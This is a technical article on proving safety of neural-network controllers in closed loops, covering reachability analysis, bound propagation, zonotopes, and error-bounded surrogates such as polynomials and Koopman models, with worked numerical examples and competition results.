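# Verifying neural-network controllers in closed loop with surrogate models and Koopman operator approximations

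## Closed loops, neural-network controllers and the safety question

A neural-network controller takes the current state of a physical system and computes the system's next input, such as the throttle of a car or the torque at a robot's joint. Engineers train these controllers by reinforcement learning, or by imitation of a slower controller that already works, and they often do well in tests. But tests cover finitely many runs, and a network may respond badly to a situation that falls between two of them. Closed-loop verification aims to prove that the network and the physical system together stay out of a set of forbidden states, from any starting point in a stated range.

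Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation, so many researchers replace part of the system with a simpler surrogate and prove safety for the simplified system. How much this helps depends on what verifying the original system directly can already achieve and where it fails.

### The braking car

A car is following another on a straight road when the car in front brakes. The *plant*, or physical system under control, is the two cars. Its *state* x lists the numbers that determine what happens next (the position, speed and acceleration of each car), and its *input* u is the acceleration commanded by the following car's controller. The controller sets u once per control period, for example every tenth of a second, and u stays fixed until the next period. The function f gives the state at the end of the period, x⁺ = f(x, u). The *controller*, or policy, is a function u = π(x), here a neural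 network. Together, the plant and controller form the *closed loop* F(x) = f(x, π(x)), in which the network's output affects the next state it receives.

A safety question also needs an *initial set* X₀, the states in which the loop may start, and an *unsafe set* U, the states it must never enter. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which presents the results of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, uses this scenario as a benchmark. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the following car starts between 10 and 11 metres at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The lead car then brakes, and for five seconds the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the required gap is 52 metres. Any state with a gap smaller than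 required belongs to U.

The *reachable set* R_t is the set of states the loop can be in after t steps, so R₀ = X₀ and R_{t+1} = F(R_t). For a nonlinear plant with a network in the loop, computing these sets exactly is generally impossible, so tools compute an *over-approximation*, a set that is guaranteed to contain R_t and is usually larger. If the over-approximation does not intersect U, the loop is safe at that step. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because some trajectory may really be unsafe or the overlap may contain only states that the loop never reaches.

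### Why a proof about the network alone falls short

Suppose someone proves that the network commands full braking whenever the gap is below 30 metres. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2·5) = 40 metres to stop. If it starts to brake at 30 metres, it hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second, even though the proven property holds throughout. With brakes twice as strong, the same network stops the car after 20 metres, so safety depends on the plant, which the proof did not cover.

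A check of the network alone will also count absurd outputs as failures even if they occur only for states that the loop never enters. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, therefore hold that such open-loop checks cannot by themselves justify the safety of the loop. Their own method also ends in a check of the network, but they first use a proof about the plant to determine what to check.

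### Safe for T steps, safe for all time

The weaker claim is that the loop is safe for T steps, meaning that none of R₀, …, R_T intersects U. A tool can prove this by computing T successive over-approximations. Teuber and colleagues object that the time bounds in practice are a matter of seconds, while a cruise control should be safe however long the trip lasts.

Safety for all time needs a different argument, since no tool can compute infinitely many sets. The usual approach is to find a set S that contains X₀, shares no state with U, and satisfies F(S) ⊆ S. The last condition makes S *forward invariant*, meaning that a loop that starts in S never leaves it. Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities that decrease along every trajectory, are one source of such sets.

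For the car, Teuber and colleagues use the set of states from which an emergency stop would still avoid a crash. If p is the gap, v the relative velocity and B the strongest available braking, these are the states with p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v². A relative acceleration a is admissible if the state one control period T later is still in the set, which gives the condition 2B(p + vT + aT²/2) > (v + aT)². A further clause covers gaps that reach their minimum in the middle of a period. Using a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with differential equations, they prove that any controller within these limits avoids collisions forever. The network checker then only has to verify that the network picks an admissible acceleration in every state of the set.

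One network with four layers of 64 neurons failed verification. About 3% of its inputs produced unsafe actions, some of which led to crashes in simulation. After two more rounds of training, the tool certified the network for trips of any length, except in a small set of states with gaps under 0.08. The lead car in this model drives at constant speed, so the scenario is less demanding than the competition's. The tool also checked eight networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 270 neurons each, taking between 17 minutes and five and a half hours per network. It proved two safe for level flight and found unsafe regions for the other six. The method requires someone to supply a safe envelope for the plant, with its proof, beforehand.

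A second way to establish claims for all time is to divide the state space into finitely many cells. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) compute which cells the loop can enter next from each cell, then follow these transitions until they find no new cells. Because there are finitely many cells, the search ends, and its result holds for any number of steps. This method also computes reachable sets over one time step to find the transitions, and an enclosure that is too loose adds transitions to cells the real loop would not enter.

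### How direct verification works

At each step, direct verification bounds the network's output over the current set of states, then propagates the states and outputs together through the plant. The resulting enclosure is the starting set for the next step.

*Bound propagation* does the first job. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in one of the leading verifiers. Most parts of a network are linear and need no approximation, but activation functions such as ReLU(z) = max(0, z) do. If z lies between a and b with a < 0 < b, ReLU lies below the line b(z − a)/(b − a) and above the line αz, for any α between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each activation it substitutes the upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the activation's coefficient, and at each linear layer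 it multiplies by the weights. When it reaches the input, it has produced two linear functions of the state, one guaranteed to lie below the network's output and the other above. The range [a, b] for each neuron comes from running the same procedure on the part of the network before that neuron. A pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

A toy loop shows why linear functions are worth the effort. The car's state is a single number x, the gap's error in metres relative to its target, and it updates as x⁺ = x + u. A network with two neurons computes u = −½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x), which equals −x/2, so the true loop halves the error at every step. The initial value of x lies between −1 and 1.

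Plain interval arithmetic bounds each neuron between 0 and 1, so u lies between −½ and ½, and x⁺ between −1.5 and 1.5. The enclosure has grown even though every trajectory shrank. The calculation keeps the range of u but discards its dependence on x, so it includes the pair x = 1, u = +½, which this network never produces. After ten steps the computed range is ±57.7, while the true range is ±0.001.

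Linear bounds keep the dependence of u on x. With the two lines for each neuron (and α = ½), they give −x/2 − ¼ ≤ u ≤ −x/2 + ¼. Adding x leaves x/2 ± ¼, so x⁺ lies between −0.75 and 0.75. After ten steps the bounds are ±0.056. They are still far wider than the true range, but they shrink, so a proof can succeed.

*Zonotopes* do something similar with sets. A zonotope is the set of all points c + β₁g₁ + … + β_m g_m, where c is a centre, the vectors g₁, …, g_m are generators and each β_i ranges over [−1, 1]. In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram, and more generators give centrally symmetric polygons with more sides. A linear map sends a zonotope to another zonotope, which is computed by mapping the centre and each generator. State and input can share the same β's, so if x = β₁ and u = −β₁/2, their sum is exactly β₁/2. Where a ReLU has to be approximated, choosing α = b/(b − a) makes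 the upper and lower lines parallel, and the strip between them adds one generator with its own β. In the toy loop this again yields ±0.75.

The plant needs its own methods because its equations contain sines and products of state variables, and it evolves in continuous time. JuliaReach, one of the tools in the competition, uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the remainder. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also represent curved sets.

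### How the error grows

Each step encloses the previous step's enclosure, so slack from early steps carries through all later ones. If each step multiplies the set's width by L and adds new slack e, the width after T steps is L^T times the initial width, plus e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1). With L = 1.1 and T = 50, the initial width grows 117-fold and the accumulated slack is 1,164e.

The shape of the enclosure also affects how tight it is. A square that rotates by 45 degrees per step returns to its original position after eight steps. If a tool encloses it in an axis-aligned box after every step, the final box has sides 16 times as long as the square's, because each enclosure discards the link between the two coordinates. Zonotopes avoid this loss, but their generators accumulate until the tool has to merge some of them, which loosens the enclosure again.

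More frequent control normally improves performance, but it makes verification harder because a controller that acts ten times as often takes ten times as many steps in the same period. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report that, in earlier work on a taxiing aircraft, a higher control frequency shrank the region in which verification succeeded.

The standard remedy is to split the initial set and treat each piece separately. On a smaller piece, the linear bounds fit the activation functions more closely, and the input ranges of many neurons no longer cross zero. In the toy loop, a single cut at x = 0 makes the linear bounds exact. Li and colleagues split along the coordinate where the width times the bound's coefficient is largest, and process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. But dividing each of n sides into k parts makes kⁿ pieces, so halving every side of a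 twelve-dimensional box gives 4,096.

### What direct tools manage in 2026

The 2026 competition had twelve benchmarks and four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach), which all ran on the same 64-core server. The table gives the time to a proof for selected benchmarks from Sasaki and colleagues. The number of steps is the time horizon divided by the control period.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
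|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 411.6 s | 134.9 s | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33.4 s | 3,465.8 s | no proof |
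| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | no proof | no entry | no proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | not stated | 500 | 227.2 s, smaller initial set | no proof | no entry |

When variants of a benchmark are counted separately, CORA produced either a proof or a confirmed violation for 21 of the 23 instances it lists, CROWN-Reach for 21 of 22 and JuliaReach for 15 of 17. These rates somewhat overstate the tools' performance. Up to eight of the instances are variants of one aircraft problem, each taking less than half a second, and CORA's cart-pole result covers an initial set with 40% of the original width in each dimension, or about 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach's list omits the standard navigation network, which the tool could not verify.

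immrax is the fastest on cruise control, at 0.12 seconds, but it answers a slightly different question: it assumes that the network acts continuously instead of once per control period. On this reading the single pendulum violates its requirement, which the other three tools prove for the sampled version. For attitude control, the report's table marks immrax's result as a violation while its text describes a successful verification.

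These runs show that verification can be slow when the initial set is split into many pieces. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach proved one double-pendulum controller safe with 72 pieces in 14 minutes, while CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces but took only 67 seconds. The difficulty of the proof also depends on more than the network's size. The navigation benchmark has two networks of identical size, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for the one trained on whole sets of states and 640 for the other.

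Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on the cart-pole to its high control frequency, which makes the tools' enclosures more conservative. They attribute those on the docking problem to its requirement, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target. CORA's enclosure of the docking spacecraft blew up even though the simulated trajectories looked stable.

The set of solved instances is essentially the same as in 2025, and the main improvement is speed, after a rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model libraries. No controller in the suite has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. Verifiers can handle some much larger networks in isolation, so much of the difficulty must come from the closed loop.

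### Where a surrogate can go

A surrogate can replace any part of the loop that makes these computations slow or loose. The proof then concerns the modified loop, and it carries over to the original only with a bound on the difference between the two, for example by enlarging the computed sets by an error bound. There are four places to put one:

- The controller. A polynomial, a smaller network or a set of linear rules takes the place of π. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues fit a separate linear model to the network in each cell of the state space and add an uncertainty term that has to cover the fitting error, after which ordinary reachability tools for differential equations can take over.
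- The sensor. A controller that steers by camera reads thousands of pixels, and no equation says which images a given state can produce. A generative network that maps the state to an image can fill the gap. Joined to the controller, it makes one network whose inputs are the few state variables, plus some extra ones for variation in the scene.
- The plant. A simpler model replaces f, either because the equations of motion are awkward to enclose or because nobody has them and only recorded trajectories exist. The neural network stays in the loop and still needs bounds at every step.
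- The whole loop. A single model replaces F, network included, so that no step of the analysis has to bound the network at all. Koopman models belong here when they are fitted to closed-loop data: they describe the loop by a larger set of coordinates in which one step is approximately a matrix multiplication, the operation that zonotopes handle without loss.

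## How a proof about a surrogate becomes a proof about the real loop

The bound that extends a proof from a surrogate to the original loop is usually on the *one-step error*, the distance between the true next state and the surrogate's next state when both start from the same state. Naderi, Hafez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* that an earlier Koopman method gives guarantees only for its fitted model, so the true trajectories may lie outside the sets it computes.

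### Inflating the surrogate's sets

Let F be the true loop and G the surrogate loop, and suppose that |F(x) − G(x)| ≤ ε for every state x in some region D. Start from Q₀ = X₀. At each step, pass the current set through the surrogate and enlarge the result by ε in every direction:

Q_{k+1} = G(Q_k) ⊕ B_ε

Here B_ε is the ball of radius ε around zero, and ⊕ adds every point of one set to every point of the other. This enlargement is called *inflation*. If Q₀, …, Q_{T−1} all lie in D, then Q_k contains the true reachable set R_k at every step up to T.

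The proof is by induction. At step 0 the two sets are equal. If Q_k contains R_k, then any true state x in R_k lies in Q_k and therefore in D, so F(x) is within ε of G(x). Since G(x) belongs to G(Q_k), F(x) belongs to Q_{k+1}. This holds for every x in R_k, so Q_{k+1} contains R_{k+1}.

A tool that cannot compute G(Q_k) exactly can use any set that contains it, and the argument still holds. If none of the resulting sets intersects the unsafe set U, the original loop is safe for T steps, even though the tool never propagated a set through the original network.

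*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec et al., 2025) describes the same idea in terms of disturbances. The surrogate is a neural network N that replaces the plant's equations. If N is within ε of the true dynamics, every true trajectory is also a trajectory of x⁺ = N(x) + d for some sequence of disturbances d no larger than ε. The proof can then use any tool that handles bounded disturbances.

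Often the surrogate replaces only the controller. Suppose it stays within δ of the network on D, and the plant's next state moves by at most L_u per unit change in the input u. Then ε = L_u·δ. If a simpler plant model with error ε_f also replaces f, the total error is at most ε_f + L_u·δ. L_u tends to be small when the control period is short. For example, a car that accelerates 1 metre per second squared too hard for a tenth of a second ends up 0.1 metres per second too fast and half a centimetre too far along.

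In *Cocktail*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) take this approach, replacing the network with a polynomial and treating the polynomial's error as an extra disturbance on the plant. (The way to bound δ differs for polynomials, smaller networks and decision trees.) They also show that some networks are much easier to replace than others. For an oscillator, they trained two networks to imitate the same controller, one of them with a penalty for reacting sharply to small changes in state. Computing an invariant set took about 32 minutes for the network trained with the penalty and around 11 hours for the other, which needed higher-degree polynomials and still had a slightly larger approximation error.

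### A worked example

The plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u is unstable because x grows by 20% per step without control. A one-neuron network, u = −0.8·tanh(x), stabilises it near zero. For small x, tanh(x) is close to x, so u = −0.8x is a natural surrogate. The initial set and the domain D are both |x| ≤ 0.5.

The difference between x and tanh(x) grows with |x|, so the controller error is largest at the ends of the interval, where δ = 0.8·(0.5 − tanh 0.5) ≈ 0.0303. The input enters the plant with a factor of 1, so ε is also 0.0303. The surrogate loop is x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8x = 0.4x. The table gives the half-widths of the sets, which are all intervals centered on zero.

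| Step | Surrogate without inflation | Inflated surrogate | True loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2303 | 0.2303 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.1224 | 0.0953 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.0793 | 0.0384 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.0505 | 0 |

Without inflation, the surrogate's sets are too small from the first step on. The inflated sets always contain the true ones and never leave D. The first inflated set also lies inside the initial interval, which makes that interval forward invariant, so the network keeps |x| ≤ 0.5 for all time.

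The inflated sets stop shrinking at a half-width of 0.0505, while the true ones shrink to zero, because ε is the largest error anywhere in D and the loop soon leaves the regions where the error is that large. On |x| ≤ 0.2303 the error is at most 0.0032. Using that value for the second step gives the true half-width, 0.0953. Mathiesen and colleagues note that their bound can also vary across the domain.

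### When the state leaves the domain

The surrogate loop 0.4x shrinks every starting state towards zero, but the true loop diverges from beyond about x = 4, because the plant adds 0.2x per step and the network's output never exceeds 0.8 in size. From x = 4.5, the true loop goes to 4.60 and then 4.72, while the surrogate goes to 1.8 and then 0.72. Applying an ε measured on |x| ≤ 0.5 to a start at 4.5 would therefore give a false proof that a diverging loop is stable.

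The inflated sets are the ones to check against D, because the surrogate's own sets can stay inside D after the true state has left it. Once the true state is outside D, ε no longer bounds the difference between the surrogate and the true system.

This condition is harder to check when D comes from recorded data. Naderi and colleagues assume that their samples come within a known distance of every state and input that the true system visits. This is circular, because the method is supposed to find the region the system visits. Checking one step at a time avoids the problem. If the current inflated set lies in the well-sampled region, the next set is valid and can be checked in turn.

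### How the error accumulates

It is often useful to have a single number for how far apart the two loops can drift. Start both from the same state, let x_k be the true trajectory and y_k the surrogate's, and let e_k = |x_k − y_k|. Suppose G stretches distances by at most a factor L, its Lipschitz constant. Then

e_{k+1} = |F(x_k) − G(y_k)| ≤ |F(x_k) − G(x_k)| + |G(x_k) − G(y_k)| ≤ ε + L·e_k

Since e₀ = 0, repeating this gives e_k ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^{k−1}), and therefore

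e_k ≤ ε(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1, the bound is kε. For L below 1, it never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.0303/0.6 = 0.0505 in the example. The slack that a verifier adds at each step accumulates by the same formula, but a better verifier does not remove ε, because ε is a real difference between two systems.

With a loop gain of 1.1 instead of 0.4, the same ε gives an error bound of 0.0303 × 57.3, or about 1.74, after 20 steps. That is more than three times the half-width of D, which is too large to prove anything. The argument fails by step 11 even if the loop starts exactly at zero, because the error bound then exceeds 0.5 and the inflated set leaves D.

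One can also split the error between the true and surrogate states so that the bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the true loop F instead of the surrogate's. The error bound ε then only has to hold at the surrogate's states, which are easy to compute. But F contains the neural network, which makes a good Lipschitz constant harder to get.

In several dimensions the formula can be very pessimistic, because L measures only the worst stretching in a single step. Take the linear surrogate with x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, L is 2.5, and the formula gives an error bound of about 60 million ε after 20 steps. But an error in x₂ that carries over into x₁ soon decays, and inflating the sets step by step shows that the total error never exceeds 10ε. It is usually better to compute the sets and use the formula only for rough estimates.

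Some methods bound the error after k steps directly, so they don't have to accumulate error bounds from step to step. Naderi and colleagues compare their model's predictions over many steps with recorded trajectories and enlarge the sets by the largest discrepancies. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2026) uses held-out samples to bound the error over a whole trajectory, and the bound holds with a chosen probability.

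### What an unsafe surrogate proves

Proofs of safety carry over from the inflated surrogate to the original loop, but counterexamples may not. Suppose a surrogate trajectory enters U at step k. The true trajectory from the same start is within e_k of it at that step, but may be just outside U. The true trajectory is certain to be in U only if every point within e_k of the surrogate's state lies in U.

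In the example, the surrogate goes from 0.5 to 0.2 in one step, so the true state is somewhere between 0.1697 and 0.2303. What follows depends on the limit that the requirement sets for x after this step:

- If the limit is 0.25, the loop is safe.
- If the limit is 0.15, the surrogate exceeds it by 0.05, which is more than 0.0303, so the original loop is unsafe.
- If the limit is 0.18, the surrogate exceeds it by only 0.02, and nothing follows.
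- If the limit is 0.21, the surrogate obeys it but the inflated set does not, and again nothing follows. (The true state is 0.2303, so trusting the surrogate here would have been a mistake.)

False alarms also happen. If x had to stay above 0.21 at this step, the surrogate would violate the requirement but the original loop would not.

Inconclusive cases with a concrete starting state are easy to resolve by simulating the original loop from that state. If the simulation enters U, the counterexample is real; otherwise it is *spurious*, and the proof needs a smaller ε or smaller sets. Mathiesen and colleagues use the same check when they certify ε itself. They use a linear approximation of the dynamics with a bounded remainder to search for a state where the error exceeds ε, then evaluate the true dynamics at any candidate they find. If the error there is within ε, they split the region in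 two and search again.

As with any over-approximation, an overlap between an inflated set and U does not show whether the real loop can reach U, because the real error may not push the state in the worst direction at every step.

### Simulation relations

So far the true state and the surrogate's state have been points in the same space, so we could measure the distance between them. A Koopman model's state is instead a longer vector z of *observables*, which are functions of the true state x, such as x and x³. The function ψ that maps x to this vector is called the *lifting*. The model starts from z = ψ(x), but after a few approximate steps z may not be the lifting of any state, because the entry for x³ need not equal the cube of the entry for x.

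Aspeel and Ozay (2024), in *A Simulation Preorder for Koopman-like Lifted Control Systems*, therefore replace "within ε" with a more general relation. For each surrogate state z, choose a set ρ(z) of original states that count as related to it. The surrogate *simulates* the original if the following conditions hold:

- Every original state x in the domain is related to its own lifting ψ(x).
- If x is related to z and both systems receive the same input, then for every next state of the original there is a possible next state of the surrogate that is related to it.
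- Whenever x is related to z, reading the physical state off z gives x.

A further condition deals with systems that can get stuck without a next state, which a deterministic plant never does.

Aspeel and Ozay prove from these conditions that every run of the original system is also a run of the surrogate. The proof is the same induction as before, with "is related to" in place of "lies in the inflated set". The result also holds with a controller in the loop, as long as the controller computes the control input from the physical states seen so far and not from z. A neural network π(x) does this, so the same network can run in both systems, and the original meets any requirement that the surrogate meets under π. In their definition, a run ends once the next state might leave the domain, so a proof of continued safety has to rule that out.

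Simulation relations can also be chained. If a second surrogate simulates the first and the first simulates the plant, the second simulates the plant. An engineer can therefore simplify in stages, checking each new surrogate only against the previous one.

For a linear surrogate z⁺ = Az + Bu + w, with w anywhere in an error set W, it is enough to check that

ψ(f(x, u)) − Aψ(x) − Bu lies in W

for all states and inputs in the domain. Balim, Aspeel and colleagues (2023), in *Koopman-inspired Implicit Backward Reachable Sets for Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, call a model with this property a *Koopman over-approximation*. If ψ(x) is just x and W is a ball of radius ε, this is the one-step error bound again.

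They use it to compute *backward reachable sets*, the states from which some choice of inputs brings the system into a target set X within a given number of steps. First they choose a set Z in the lifted space such that only states of X lift into Z. Then they look for states x and inputs u for which Aψ(x) + Bu + w lies in Z for every w in W. For any such pair, the lifting of the real next state equals Aψ(x) + Bu plus an error from W, so it lies in Z, which means the real next state is in X. Repeating the step gives the sets for longer horizons.

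In a backward computation, the error set shrinks the set of states that count as able to reach the target, whereas in a forward computation it enlarges the reachable set. Both effects are conservative. The domain condition is also met automatically, because each backward step only admits states and inputs from the region where W is valid.

Balim and colleagues tried this on a Duffing oscillator, a system whose restoring force includes a term in x³. Using position, velocity and x³ as observables, they reported errors of 0.0005 for position, 0.0004 for velocity and 0.0133 for x³. The first two are small because the cubic term is one of the coordinates. Once they had the model, computing the ten-step set took 0.41 seconds, compared with 74 seconds for a standard method that needs the equations of motion. On a pendulum, the standard method was faster, taking 85 seconds, while theirs took 245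 seconds with the extra observable sin θ and 953 seconds without it.

Aspeel and Ozay built three models of a Duffing oscillator, each with different observables. They estimated the models' errors statistically from samples, so the theorem is rigorous but the W they put into it is not certain. Bounding W in the worst case is a separate problem. Comparing two such models is also hard in practice, and their test of which simulates which was inconclusive until they added 10 to every error bound.

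A backward computation leaves the choice of input open, but a trained network fixes the input at π(x) for each state x. Verifying the network therefore means showing that, for every x in the set, π(x) is among the inputs that work. Teuber and colleagues check the cruise-control network against its admissible accelerations in much the same way.

### From the model to the machine

Even a correct proof of this kind shows only that the network, evaluated in exact arithmetic and connected to the model f, avoids U at the sampled times. A real machine differs from that description in several ways.

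**Plant model and hardware.** The real car has tyres that wear and brakes that fade, and f describes neither exactly. The controller also reads sensors instead of the true state, and the actuator may not deliver the commanded input. Suppose the real system follows x⁺ = f(x, π(x + s) + r) + w, where s is the sensor error, r the error in the input and w everything else that f gets wrong. If L_π is the network's own Lipschitz constant, the one-step error of a surrogate controller grows from L_u·δ to at most

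|w| + L_u(δ + |r| + L_π|s|)

The inflation argument still holds with this larger ε, but the sensor term can be large. For a cart-pole, Wang and colleagues compute Lipschitz bounds of 360 for one of their original controllers and 73 for the network they trained to be smooth. A sensor error of 0.001 could therefore shift the command by up to 0.36 with the original controller and 0.07 with the smooth one.

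The bound on w has to come from measurements, not from a proof. Naderi and colleagues fit their model directly to data recorded on the hardware, a small racing robot, but they still have to assume a known bound on the noise.

**Sampled times and the time between them.** Suppose two cars are half a metre apart and closing at 2.5 metres per second, with a constant relative acceleration of 5 metres per second squared pushing them apart. If the control period is one second, both samples look safe because the gap is half a metre each time. But halfway between the samples, the calculated gap is −0.125 metres, which means the cars have already crashed.

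A crude remedy is to inflate the sampled sets by VT/2, where V is an upper bound on the state's speed and T is the sampling period. This covers the times between samples because the state is always within VT/2 of its value at the start or end of the period. More exact methods analyze the continuous motion. For example, *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) proves that a car that must not pass a goal is safe at every time within a control cycle, even when the cycle's length varies between T/2 and T.

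Discretisation can also distort the sampled states themselves. Balim and colleagues model their pendulum with Euler's method, which holds the rates of change constant over each step of a tenth of a second. Near upright and with no input, a small tilt growing at the pendulum's natural rate increases by 47% per step under the differential equation but by only 39% in the Euler model. A proof about the Euler model needs a further error bound before it applies to the pendulum.

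**Real numbers and floating point.** Computers round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which can come out as 0 in double precision. The paper objects that existing verifiers are sound only for the full-precision network, which is not the one that runs. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the discrepancies between real and floating-point arithmetic are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs. The problem is older than neural controllers, and *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) already treats rounding and discretisation as errors that a digital controller must tolerate.

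Rounding errors matter more when a proof leaves less margin. In the tanh example, the first inflated set ends at 0.2303 and the limit is 0.5, so the proof still holds with a rounding error of a millionth. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) describes a robot whose proof leaves no margin. The robot drives towards a wall at distance p, and in each period of length T it may choose any speed v ≥ 0 with p − Tv ≥ 0. In exact arithmetic it never hits the wall, but when p is close to zero, even a tiny error in v can cause a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because small errors can still push the robot forward until it hits the wall, so it must be able to reverse. If the error in v is at most δ_v, the robot can safely choose any v, including a negative one, that satisfies p − T(v + δ_v) ≥ 0.

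The earlier cruise-control proof has the same weakness. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert found that its set of permitted accelerations does not tolerate errors in the controller's output. They modified the set, proved it safe for errors up to a stated bound, and used a tool that generates fixed-point code for the network with a rounding error below that bound.

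## Replacing the controller by a polynomial, a smaller network or a tree

A surrogate controller that stays within δ of the network adds L_u·δ to the one-step error of the loop. Comparing the two controllers at many sampled states gives an estimate of δ, but a proof needs a bound that also holds between the samples. How much work it takes to find that bound depends mostly on the kind of surrogate.

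The bound δ is needed only if the original network still controls the machine. If an engineer installs the replacement instead, the proof applies to it directly but doesn't cover the original network.

### Polynomials fitted to the whole network

A polynomial plus an error interval is a Taylor model, which tools for nonlinear plants already know how to handle. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, build the polynomial from the network's values on a grid. For one state variable, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the *Bernstein polynomial* of degree d is

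B_d(x) = Σ_{k=0}^{d} π(k/d) · C(d, k) · x^k · (1 − x)^{d−k}

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of d. The factors after π(k/d) are never negative and sum to 1, so B_d(x) is a weighted average of the network's values, with most of the weight on grid points near x. These weights are binomial probabilities, and the average distance from x to the grid points is at most 1/(2√d). If the network has Lipschitz constant L, its value changes by at most L times the distance, so B_d(x) is within L/(2√d) of π(x).

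For m state variables with degrees d₁, …, d_m, on a box whose longest side is w, the bound becomes

δ ≤ (L/2) · w · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/d_m)

Halving it requires four times the degree in every variable. The grid has (d₁ + 1)·…·(d_m + 1) points, so this takes about 4^m times as many evaluations of the network.

Huang and colleagues estimate the constant L by bounding it for each layer, using the norm of the weight matrix and the range of inputs the layer receives, and multiplying the results. The product is a safe upper bound but is often too large. In the two-neuron toy loop, where u = −x/2 for x between −1 and 1, the weight norms alone give L = 1, although the true value is ½. The Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 equals −x/2 exactly, but the formula only guarantees an error below 1, which is twice the network's largest output.

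A second bound comes from dividing the box into small cells and comparing the network with the polynomial at the centre of each. Between the centre and any other point in the cell, each function can change by at most L times half the cell's diagonal, so the error anywhere in the cell is at most the error at the centre plus L times the full diagonal. In the toy loop, 200 cells give a certified error bound of 0.01. Refitting the polynomial to the current set at every step gives an enclosure of ±0.0012 after ten steps, close to the true ±0.001.

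The cost rises steeply with the number of state variables. The table assumes L = 1 and a box with sides of length 2.

| State variables | Degree per variable for a bound of 0.01 | Grid points for that polynomial | Cells for a sampling slack of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 | 200 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 400 million | 80,089 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 26 billion |

In practice, ReachNN uses polynomials of degree 1 to 3 in each variable and relies on the sampling bound. At each control step, it fits a polynomial on a box around the current set and passes the polynomial and its error interval to Flow*, a reachability tool for differential equations. Flow* computes the set at the end of the period, and ReachNN fits the next polynomial around that set. This also satisfies the domain condition, because each polynomial only has to be accurate on the current set.

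Huang and colleagues tried this on six plants with two to four state variables, using four networks for each plant and checking whether the loop reaches a target region. ReachNN proved 16 of the 24 cases, taking from 108 seconds to almost three hours. Most of the error bound was slack. On the initial box of one example, the sampled errors were around 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks, while the bounds reported for that example were about 0.02. For the ReLU network, the sampled error was around 10⁻¹² and the reported bound was 0.009. The sampled error was probably that small because the network is linear on so small a box, and Bernstein polynomials reproduce linear functions exactly.

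Sherlock, a tool by Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan from the same year, fits its polynomials by regression on sampled inputs and outputs, and accepts only ReLU networks. Each ReLU is either on or off, so an optimiser can represent it with a binary variable and bound the gap between the network and the polynomial without a global Lipschitz constant. Sherlock proved all six ReLU cases in Huang and colleagues' comparison in 3 to 139 seconds. ReachNN also proved them, but took 7 to about 460 times as long.

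### Polynomials carried through the layers

Approximating one neuron at a time avoids the grid over the state space. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) starts with the current state written as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the initial state x₀ plus an error interval. A linear layer maps Taylor models to Taylor models. At each neuron, the tool computes the range of the incoming sum, fits a polynomial in one variable to the activation function on that range, bounds the error, and substitutes the sum's Taylor model into the polynomial. After the last layer, the control input is also a Taylor model in x₀, and the plant analysis continues from there.

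The fit at each neuron has one variable, regardless of the number of state variables. The polynomials in x₀ gain terms as that number increases, but much more slowly than a grid gains points. With twelve state variables, a polynomial of degree 4 has up to 1,820 terms.

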